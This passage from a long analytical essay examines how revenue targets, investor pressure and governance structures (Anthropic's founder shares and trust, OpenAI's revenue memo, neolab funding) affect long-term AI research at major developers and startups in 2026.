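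That dependence could still matter. Google has caught up with its rivals while continuing to spend more cash than it brings in, which makes it easier to tell whether competition or investor pressure better explains its choices. If competition was the main obstacle, Google should now be able to return some researchers and chips to slower programmes. If it keeps moving them to Gemini while Gemini is near the top, investor pressure will become a more convincing explanation.

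## Research decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to fund their researchers or overrule them. Albergotti (2026) writes in *The real reason not to IPO* that both were once essentially research laboratories, with no revenue model or Wall Street analysts to worry about. By December 2026 Anthropic had listed on the stock market and OpenAI was preparing to.

The evidence about the two companies is lopsided. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's research decisions comes from unhappy employees and leaked memos. Anthropic's prospectus describes in detail who controls the company, but Anthropic wrote it to sell shares, and no comparable leak has shown how its researchers compete for chips.

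### OpenAI before ChatGPT

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled in a 2025 letter to staff that the founders had sat around a kitchen table wondering what research to do, without thinking about products or a business model. Živě.cz's *Elon Musk se může radovat. OpenAI zůstane neziskovou organizací* published the letter in Czech.

Two of OpenAI's biggest early projects were a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. The Dota program beat the reigning world champions in 2019. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, explained in 2021 that other fields offered far more data to learn from.

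OpenAI therefore dropped a slow programme before it had a chatbot to protect, although it had already set up a for-profit arm and taken money from Microsoft. Neither project became a product, but OpenAI later used a reinforcement-learning algorithm from those years to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. This fits Nelson's view that basic research often proves useful in areas far from the one where it began.

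### Moving resources to ChatGPT

By early 2026, OpenAI had 800 million users and had to justify a $500 billion valuation. In February, ten current and former employees described a shift away from experimental work in a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times also carried. Several people close to the company said that executives often refused computing credits to researchers who worked on anything other than language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

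Ten people is a lot for a story like this, but the report gives no figures for how much computing power moved. It names three people who left over the change in strategy, and only Jerry Tworek clearly left over long-term research. Andrea Vallone had worked on protecting users who became emotionally attached to ChatGPT, which two people familiar with her departure called an "impossible" task. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

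Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI had "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on long-term questions beyond any one product. That could be true without contradicting the employees. If 300 projects shared 3% of the company's research compute equally, each would get 0.01%, which might be enough to explore an idea but not to show that it works in a large model. Chen also said that long-term research takes up most of OpenAI's compute, which is harder to reconcile with the employees' account.

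The employees gave more than one reason for the shift. A former employee said that Google and Anthropic had stronger models and OpenAI could no longer risk slowing down. The "code red" of December 2025 supports this explanation. According to The American Bazaar, when Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT, he also shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. At least the first two were fairly obvious sources of income, so OpenAI delayed near-term revenue to catch up with Google. It has since returned to advertising. Competition and the need for revenue are hard to separate at an independent developer, though, because a company that falls behind will find it harder to raise money.

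Investors did not necessarily want OpenAI to spend more on research. Jenny Xiao, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage had "shifted from research to user behaviour", because hundreds of millions of people were used to ChatGPT. An investor who believes this has little reason to object when OpenAI takes chips away from a long-term project.

### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

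Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees. He helped build GPT-4 and the company's first coding models, and then ran the team working on reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He resigned in January 2026, telling colleagues that some of the research he hoped to do was difficult to pursue at OpenAI.

The research Tworek had in mind was continual learning. He explains in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that when a current model fails at a task, it has no good way to update its knowledge from the failure. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

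People familiar with the dispute, however, said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. If so, the dispute was partly scientific and might have ended the same way at a company with unlimited money. Any lab has to reject weak ideas, and outsiders can't tell whether Tworek's was one of them.

Tworek himself blamed the company's priorities. He told the podcast Core Memory that high-risk research had become hard to do at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he objected that measures such as user growth now came first. He also complained that all the major developers, which include Google, were building nearly identical technology and pushing researchers towards short-term wins.

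Tworek later started a company, Core Automation, to develop new learning algorithms, so he benefits if people believe that large developers neglect them. But he had just led one of OpenAI's most successful projects. If a researcher with that record could not get enough compute for an unconventional idea, less senior researchers probably had even less chance.

Continual learning also fits poorly with how OpenAI sells its models. It serves the same model to very many people at once, which keeps costs down and lets it test the model before release. A model that changed its parameters for each customer might need a separate copy for each, and it could develop bad behaviour after testing. Some of the reluctance to pursue continual learning may therefore resemble Xerox's trouble with personal computers, which did not suit a business that charged by the copy.

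### The success of reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models are the strongest evidence that commercial pressure does not always limit a developer to small improvements. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions. The project, known inside the company as Q\* and later Strawberry, led to the o1 model in September 2024. Other developers soon built their own reasoning models.

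The work could easily have failed, but OpenAI continued it without needing a patient parent company through the two years after ChatGPT's launch, when it was raising money and competing for customers.

The project had several advantages that continual learning lacks. Computers can check the answers to many maths and coding problems, so researchers could quickly see whether the method was working. The project also built on the language models OpenAI was already selling, and its results could go straight into ChatGPT. In terms of the earlier example, it was a Project B with a quick early test. OpenAI's record suggests that it will fund high-risk research if early results are clear and success would improve its main product. Tworek's experience suggests that it is much less willing when those conditions don't hold.

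### The automated researcher

In March 2026 OpenAI said its new research goal, its "North Star" for the next few years, was to build an AI system that could tackle large, complex problems by itself (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). The plan would combine its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. OpenAI's Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

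OpenAI's first step was to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Pachocki defined this as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached this goal. Its target date for a fully automated researcher is March 2028, according to MindStudio's *OpenAI's Automated AI Researcher*.

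Two years is several product cycles for OpenAI, so this is a long-horizon bet, but OpenAI can sell most of what it builds along the way. A system that designs and runs experiments has to write code, use software tools and work for long periods without help, and customers pay for the same abilities in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki says that experiments that used to take him a week of coding can now be finished by AI in a weekend. He wants to keep improving how well tools like Codex solve problems and bring them into new scientific fields.

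A programme like this can survive heavy profit pressure because investors see progress and revenue along the way. It also shows why it can be misleading to ask whether a company does long-term research. OpenAI is spending heavily on a distant goal, but that goal favours research that also improves today's language models. Research on a different kind of architecture, or on robots that learn from the physical world, would do little for Codex in the meantime.

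Defenders of the plan could reply that an automated researcher would eventually make those neglected projects cheaper. As the earlier arithmetic showed, it can be reasonable to build better research tools first and start a seven-year programme later. But this argument depends on OpenAI giving slow programmes access to the tools once it has them. An automated researcher will need chips, just as Tworek did, and executives will still decide which of its ideas get them.

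### Brockman's memo on revenue

OpenAI's commercial demands on its staff grew during 2026. In March, Fidji Simo, then in charge of its applications, told employees to make ChatGPT a productivity tool and turn its users into "high-compute users", according to Financial Express' *‘ChatGPT must be a productivity tool,’ OpenAI CEO tells staff*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted that the company "wasn't even in the conversation" about coding agents early in the year. Perez reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* that, according to Brockman, business customers brought in most of OpenAI's revenue by the third quarter, up from about 30%.

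On 3 December Brockman sent staff a memo replacing weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as OpenAI's main business measure. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes the memo from Bloomberg's reporting, and Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes a copy that CNBC saw. Brockman told staff to plan around six months instead of two years.

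Discounting future money does not in itself rule out slow research, because a distant payoff can still be worth more than a quick one if it is large enough. The discount rate and the planning period matter much more. Neither report gives a rate, but the earlier example shows how much the choice between projects depends on it. Project A would probably bring in 160 after one year, and Project B has a small chance of bringing in 2,000 after seven.

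| What staff count | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue, discounted at 10% a year | 131 | 205 |
| Expected revenue, discounted at 30% a year | 111 | 64 |
| Revenue expected within six months | 0 | 0 |

A overtakes B at a discount rate of about 19%. A strict six-month limit would exclude both, since even the quicker project takes a year. The planning period could therefore harm long-term research far more than the discounting.

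Brockman probably did not intend the limit to be that strict. In one example, he told staff to favour a region with more "future expected revenue" over one with more users, so they are supposed to count money the company has not yet earned. A six-month plan could also be one stage of a longer programme, as the research intern was.

He gave two reasons for the change, and they support different explanations. The first was that OpenAI would soon be a public company, with "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". This is unusually direct evidence that profit pressure shortens horizons, because it comes from the company's president addressing his own staff. The second was that "two years is an eternity in AI". If technology is changing too fast for anyone to plan, Google should also be shortening its plans, regardless of who owns it.

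Brockman also wrote in the memo that the more efficient OpenAI became, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes". Research that makes models cheaper to run would therefore count as useful, but the computing power it saved would go first to customers. He added that revenue pays for later research, and told staff to resist any pressures that "get in the way of the mission".

Brockman said OpenAI would still make long-term bets such as AI drug development and would keep investing to stay at the frontier of reasoning models. Drug development is a real exception to a six-month plan, because a new drug usually takes about a decade to reach patients, but reasoning models are hardly an exception, since they are among the main things OpenAI sells. Neither report mentions continual learning, although drug development may have been only one example of the long-term bets Brockman had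 in mind.

It is unclear how far the memo applies to researchers. It replaced a measure that mattered mainly to product teams, and OpenAI still has its March 2028 research goal, which is well over six months away. The memo is also too recent to have changed much. Its effect will depend on whether executives start asking for revenue estimates when researchers apply for computing credits.

### How coding helped pay for slower research at Anthropic

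Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Hobart (2026) argues in *Understanding Anthropic* that the company concentrated from the start on one big bet, that language models would become generally useful as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Four of the founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on these "scaling laws" and left OpenAI ten months after publishing it. The bet was unusual enough at the time that Hobart did not at first take Anthropic seriously as a business.

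Anthropic had little to sell for its first two years, so investors paid for this research. One of them was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested about $500 million in 2022 and collapsed later that year. Anthropic survived because it had already received the money. Raising a lot at once protected it from financing risk, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model predicts.

Programmers turned out to be ideal customers for Anthropic. Hobart reports that the heaviest business users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, spend about 20 times as much per month as business customers who don't use it. Some of the software they write also uses Claude whenever it runs, which brings in more revenue later. Anthropic's own programmers use Claude Code too, so the company's best-selling product also speeds up its experiments.

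Anthropic's interpretability research began well before any of this income. Christopher Olah, one of the founders, leads the work, and the company published its first papers on it in 2021, more than a year before it released Claude. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular ideas, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see what changes. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything.

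In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That would be six years after the first papers, and Anthropic has released many models since those papers. Interpretability is therefore a long-horizon bet by the definition used here, and an independent developer has sustained it without a rich parent company. It may also be relatively cheap, since researchers can study a model that Anthropic has already paid to train.

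Sales of coding tools have made this research easier to continue, though they were not the reason it began. With revenue of about $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic can keep an interpretability team without persuading investors that the team will soon make money. It does not publish what the team costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team's share of staff and compute has grown or shrunk. That share could shrink, making the team a lower priority, even if its budget grew.

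Biology has a closer link to sales. Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for life scientists in 2025, and the investor presentation on its listing website includes a chapter about the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. A drug company may wait ten years for a new medicine, but it pays Anthropic as soon as its scientists start using Claude, so Anthropic takes much less of the risk than Alphabet does with Isomorphic Labs. Anthropic has also hired John Jumper, who led AlphaFold. His last job at Google was on a coding team, however, so the hire alone doesn't show how much biology Anthropic plans to do.

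If profit pressure is what matters, long-term research should have suffered more at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI was losing cash much faster in 2026. The public evidence fits this prediction. OpenAI dropped Sora, refused Tworek's requests and told staff to plan around a six-month horizon, and no similar reports have come out of Anthropic.

But Anthropic also had less to cut. It never built a video generator or a robot hand, and its main long-term goal, AI that improves AI, is close to OpenAI's. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI. Anthropic may have chosen its research in 2021, when it left the other kinds behind at OpenAI. Its income is not secure either. The Los Angeles Times reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that many customers can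 stop spending whenever they like.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic knew that selling shares might weaken its commitment to slow or unprofitable work, so it set up several protections. The first is its legal form as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

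Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors be patient but does little to force them to be. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public benefit, and in a listed company they need a stake of 2% or $2 million, whichever is smaller. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and Brockman still made revenue its main business measure.

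The second protection is the founders' vote. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each but can never add up to more than 49.9% of all votes. A single Class F share has the other 50.1%. The founders hold it through their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express. The share pays no dividends, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

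If every outside shareholder voted for directors who promised to close Anthropic's interpretability team, any four founders could still defeat them. The outsiders would have a chance only if the founders could not reach a majority, in which case the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Olah has one of the founders' seven votes, so interpretability has an advocate among the people who control the company.

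The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, and have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would keep their majority vote even after giving it away. Once fewer than three founders remain, the arrangement would last another 90 days according to Lichtenberg, or about three years according to the Los Angeles Times.

The third protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic's success. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it choose directors. Boston 25 News carried an Associated Press report on how Anthropic fills its seven board seats.

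| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust |
| Three | Shareholders, which in practice means the founders if they agree |
| One | The Trust nominates a director, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

Anthropic says the Trust elects a majority of the board. But the founders will probably control the nominating committee, so they can block the Trust's choice for the seventh seat, which could break a tie. The Trust therefore securely controls only three of the seven seats. Employees get special Class E shares that vote on a few matters, and thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

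The trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members could probably recognise a chief executive who was misleading the board, but they would find it harder to judge whether interpretability research should get another 5% of the chips.

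These protections stop shareholders from removing the founders but do less about the founders' incentives. In Stein's model, managers become short-sighted when they expect to sell some of their stock at today's price, whether or not anyone can dismiss them. The day after Anthropic's shares started trading, Dario Amodei sold about 3.37 million of them for more than $280 million, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). That was about 1.4% of his holding. Putting 1.4% into Stein's formula, with the same 10% required return and an α of 0.5, raises the lowest return a manager would accept from 10% to about 19%.

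The formula was not designed for a founder who has promised to give away most of his wealth, and such a founder may care much less about the share price than most managers do. But a long fall in the price would still affect everyone at Anthropic. Shares are a large part of what AI developers offer their researchers, and a low price would make hiring and raising money more expensive.

### Google's letter of 2004

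Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made a similar case to investors 22 years earlier. In their *Founders' IPO Letter*, they wrote that outside pressure too often led companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. They refused to forecast earnings and compared managers who chase short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scales every half hour.

| | Google in 2004 | Anthropic in 2026 |
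|---|---|---|
| Who had the votes | Page, Brin and the chief executive had 37.6%; all executives and directors together had 61.4% | Seven founders acting together have 50.1% |
| What the votes depend on | Owning shares with ten votes each | Remaining a member of Founder LLC |
| Legal duty to the public | None beyond an ordinary company's | That of a public benefit corporation |
| Who can check the founders | Shareholders, once insiders have sold enough | The Trust, up to a point |

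In the letter, Page and Brin made more modest claims about research than people tend to remember. They looked three to five years ahead, but usually expected a project to show some benefit within a year or two. They were willing to fund a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, and they encouraged employees to spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. But they expected to devote "the vast majority" of Google's resources to improving search and advertising, and they admitted that their long-term focus might be the wrong strategy.

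Google's founders kept control by changing the rules again, proposing a new class of shares without votes in April 2012. Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* defends the new shares as protection from short-term pressure. In an extract published by the Associated Press (2012), the letter gives the example of the phone system Android, which took more than three years to ship on its first handset and another three to catch on. Two years after the share proposal, Google bought DeepMind and began paying for its losses.

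Google's history is encouraging for Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much of Google's long-term research depended on the founders' voting control and how much on the company's money. Google was already profitable when it listed, and its advertising income grew for most of the next two decades, so its patient founders seldom had to choose between a long-term project and the company's survival. Anthropic was roughly breaking even when it listed, and it has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

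Voting control also protects long-term research only if the founders want it. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes when the company cut jobs at FAIR. Google's founders also held a majority when DeepMind turned towards products after 2022, and Brin pushed its staff to move faster on coding. If Anthropic's founders decided that interpretability was a distraction, the Class F share would make it easier for them to end that research.

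Figures on other listings do not settle the matter. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control, so a company's promise may explain both its share structure and its returns. Three-year share returns are also weak evidence about research that takes seven years.

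### When the public benefit is costly

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if serving the public becomes costly. She doubted that people in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. She also wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their safety rules if Chinese competitors offered models with fewer restrictions.

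Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, sees more value in the legal form. He says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, while the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But he also says the Trust cannot make everyday decisions at Anthropic and may not be able to remove a majority of directors if it disagrees with them.

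Everyday decisions matter most for research. A slow programme is less likely to end in a board vote than in a series of small refusals, as happened at OpenAI. The Trust might never hear about these refusals. Even if it did, benefiting humanity is such a broad purpose that directors could defend giving chips either to interpretability, because it makes AI safer, or to customers, because the revenue keeps a responsible company at the frontier.

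It is also unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost interest in safety and tried to replace directors. Michael Hiltzik raises this question in the Los Angeles Times and recalls Google's promise in the 2004 letter not to be evil. Seven years later, American regulators accused Google of deceiving users about their privacy. Unlike that promise, Anthropic's duty has legal force, but no company of Anthropic's size has tested such a duty. Earlier listed public benefit corporations, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker, are far smaller.

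Gadinis expects the listing to help, because a public company has to disclose more and answer more questions. That could make it harder for Anthropic to abandon its commitments quietly. The listing could also have the effect Stein described, since investors will see revenue every quarter but not which experiments the company gave up to increase that revenue.

### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, above the offering price of $83. They fell below $83 within a week, then recovered to $112 on 1 December. According to CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price*, this was a 50% rise from the lowest point, which implies a low of about $75.

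Hardly any of the explanations for these swings had to do with Anthropic's research spending. Reports mentioned doubts about whether AI investments would pay off, a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Amodeis' share sales. Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager, said in *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) that investors saw nothing wrong with the company but were sceptical of the market. According to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), the shares recovered after an important index added them and after news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards.

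The trading shows that Anthropic's value can fall by a third in days for reasons unrelated to its researchers' work. An independent company that needed to sell shares that week would have raised much less money for the same research. Anthropic had already collected its proceeds, so the fall did not force any cuts.

Two weeks of share prices cannot show whether the listing has made Anthropic less patient. Bernstein followed newly listed companies for five years before concluding that their inventions had become less influential. Anthropic has not yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company, so nobody can measure how strongly its shares react to a disappointing one. The reaction could be severe, because at about $87 a share investors were valuing the company at some 40 times its sales over the previous year, a valuation that Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management said "assumes years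 of rapid growth".

Anthropic's listing may already have increased the pressure on OpenAI. Investors can now compare OpenAI with a rival that has higher revenue and much smaller operating losses. Pejic argues that they will buy OpenAI's shares only at a heavy discount. Brockman sent his memo about revenue two weeks after Anthropic's first day of trading.

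## Startups funded to do research before they have a product

Discovery Loop, a four-month-old company, announced on 2 December 2026 that it had raised $1.2 billion. It had 43 employees but no product or launch date, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). The next day, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff to plan around six months instead of two years.

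Many other young AI companies are in a similar position. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories, or "neolabs", founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. They depend on investors for almost all their funding, which makes them the clearest counterexample to the claim that startups must pursue revenue.

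| Company and founder | Research | Money raised | Promised timetable | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, or SSI (Ilya Sutskever, 2024) | A new method for building AI that is safe and far more capable than people | About $8 billion, mostly from Nvidia | No product before superintelligence | Expanding its computing power; one investor expected a first model around the start of September 2026 |
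| Thinking Machines Lab (Mira Murati, 2025) | AI models that customers can adapt | $2 billion, led by Andreessen Horowitz, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | A first product within months | Offers Tinker, a service for customising models |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun, 2025) | World models | $1.03 billion, from investors including Cathay Innovation and Bezos Expeditions | Fundamental research first, with no quick revenue | Raised its first large round in March 2026 |
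| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and two others, 2026) | Automated research, starting with machine learning | $1.2 billion, led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures | No dates | Sharing early results with a few companies |

A fifth company is Ineffable Intelligence, run by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Silver wants to build systems that learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning, instead of mainly from human writing. In early 2026 he was raising about $1 billion in a round led by the venture firm Sequoia.

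Silver's and LeCun's companies are pursuing the research furthest from today's language models. But both are about a year old, so there has been little time to see how long their investors will wait for a product. AMI Labs raised its $1.03 billion within four months of its founding, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Dean's reason for leaving Google

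Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Axios reports that he told The New York Times their new company, Discovery Loop, might make decisions that were not necessarily in its purest financial interest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally make such decisions. As at Anthropic, however, the legal form does little to force them to.

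Stein's model of short-sighted managers gives Dean's argument some support. The founders of a private startup cannot easily sell their shares at today's price, and the company has no earnings for investors to extrapolate from. But Dean did not name any project that Google had refused to fund.

Dean also gave a different account in his first public talk after leaving Google. Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026) summarises him as saying that large technology companies are better suited to building infrastructure and paying for long-term research, while a small startup team can concentrate on one goal without having to coordinate a big organisation, and can now rent world-class computing power. On this account, Dean gained focus by leaving Google but may have given up some long-term support for his research.

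In the same talk, Dean recommended working on problems that take about five years. He said a 20-year problem is probably too ambitious without a clear way to attack it, while a two-year problem may be too obvious to lead to a major breakthrough (Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick*).

Discovery Loop's AI agents propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again. They are starting with the company's own machine-learning work, and Dean hopes to apply the method later to medicine and solar energy. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate AI research, so Discovery Loop adds less variety than AMI or Ineffable would. The company reports more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement and claims that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations Dean knows. It has not published the measurements behind the productivity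 claim.

### Why Google backed Discovery Loop

Four of Google's best-known engineers left to start Discovery Loop, which Google helped fund. In the August memo announcing the change, Pichai described Google as a founding investor and cloud partner that would also collaborate with the company on machine-learning systems and infrastructure.

Investing in an outside company appeals to Google partly because it can share in the payoff without bearing the whole cost. Suppose a company is pursuing Project B, the seven-year gamble that costs 100, and Google buys a tenth of the company for 10. If the company spends 50 on Google's computing power, and Google earns its overall cloud margin of about 36% on the sale, Google makes a profit of 18, more than recovering its investment before anyone knows whether the research works. In exchange, it gives up nine-tenths of the payoff. The advantage is smaller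 when chips are scarce, because Google could have earned the same 18 from another customer.

Moving research outside the company also makes its cost less visible. Salaries and chips for an internal team add to the operating loss that Alphabet reports every quarter for AI research, while a minority stake in another company does not, although changes in the stake's value can still affect Alphabet's net profit. Stein's example of Analog Devices suggests that this difference could matter to managers who worry about quarterly results.

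Discovery Loop's biggest gain may be that Google can no longer move Dean's team to urgent coding work, as it did with John Jumper. An outside company can therefore more believably promise to tolerate early failure, as Manso recommends, at least until its money runs out.

Alphabet has put other risky long-term projects in separate companies, such as Isomorphic Labs, and it owns part of both SSI and Anthropic. These investments give it a share in several approaches that DeepMind might not pursue. If the research fails, Alphabet may still learn from it, as large companies learned from the failed startups in Zhang's study.

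DeepMind's researchers may have less computing power for their own projects because Discovery Loop now also needs chips from Google. Tech Brew cites a CNBC report that they were frustrated by Google's sales of scarce computing power to other laboratories, including Anthropic, because the sales limited their work. A parent company that supports long-term research at other firms can therefore make such research harder for its own staff.

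Google also has little influence over these companies once other suppliers want to work with them. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until Nvidia invested in July 2026 and gave it access to a new generation of Nvidia systems, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

### How their computing power compares

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI was at less of a disadvantage than its funding suggested. He argued that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many kinds of work.

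A gap remains even after accounting for the first part of that argument. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D alone in 2025, more than three times what SSI had raised in total by the time Sutskever spoke. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would cover about 23 days of OpenAI's total R&D spending that year, and SSI's $8 billion about five months.

The second part is stronger, because a startup only has to match what a large developer gives to one slow programme. A programme given the equivalent of 5% of OpenAI's R&D payments to Microsoft would have received about $530 million a year, while Discovery Loop could spend $400 million a year for three years. A researcher in Jerry Tworek's position, unable to get enough chips for continual learning at OpenAI, might therefore have more computing power at a well-funded startup.

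That advantage disappears when an idea needs a frontier-scale training run. SSI reached this stage in July 2026, when it said its research was "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Neither company disclosed how much computing power SSI already had, so outsiders cannot tell how close the increase will bring it to OpenAI or Google.

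Thinking Machines has announced the largest plan, which is to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, with the first due in early 2027, according to Nvidia. That would be roughly half the power that all of OpenAI's data centres used at the end of 2025. OpenAI expected its first gigawatt of the same equipment in the second half of 2026. Thinking Machines' systems will serve customers as well as train models.

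Such deals can also end up smaller than announced. Nvidia's $100 billion deal with OpenAI was later cut substantially, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. A gigawatt of AI equipment costs tens of billions of dollars, so Thinking Machines will need far more from investors, lenders or customers than the $2 billion it raised in 2025.

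### How long the freedom has lasted

SSI has gone the longest without revenue. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees and said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. By July 2026 it had still given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026).

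Nvidia invested only after getting "rare access" to SSI's research (NVIDIA, 2026). The first $3 billion or so paid for an early test, and the next $5 billion came after an expert buyer had seen the results. Staged financing like this can support slow research without sales. SSI also found one way around Arrow's problem, that nobody can judge secret information without seeing it, by showing its work to one trusted company.

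However, Nvidia invested partly to win a customer from Google, and SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. The size of the investment is therefore weaker evidence of the research's quality than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

SSI or its investors may be losing patience. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund owns part of SSI, said the company intended to launch its first language model within days. Releasing one would mean abandoning the original plan to wait for superintelligence.

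The report of investor pressure has no named source, and Sutskever had already given other reasons for changing the plan. In the November 2025 interview, he said that superintelligence might take longer than expected and that letting people see powerful AI at work was valuable. An early release could therefore reflect a change of mind about safety as much as a concession to investors.

Globes also cites experts who believe that SSI's model can update its own parameters as it reads. If they are right, a startup without a product has made progress on continual learning, which OpenAI was reluctant to fund in the form Tworek proposed. But these experts were speculating about a model that SSI had not described publicly.

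Thinking Machines is a much weaker counterexample, because it never planned to go long without a product. It had no revenue when it raised $2 billion in July 2025, but Murati promised a product in "the next couple months", according to BusinessLive's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025). The company launched Tinker that October, eight months after opening.

Thinking Machines Lab had difficulty keeping people. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in autumn 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Nearly two-thirds of the original team had come from OpenAI.

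Murati appointed Soumith Chintala, who helped create PyTorch, to replace Zoph. Nvidia invested in the company two months later, so the departures did not cut off its funding. They may still have set back its research. An investor's promise to be patient does not stop a larger company from hiring a startup's researchers.

### Why investors accept the wait

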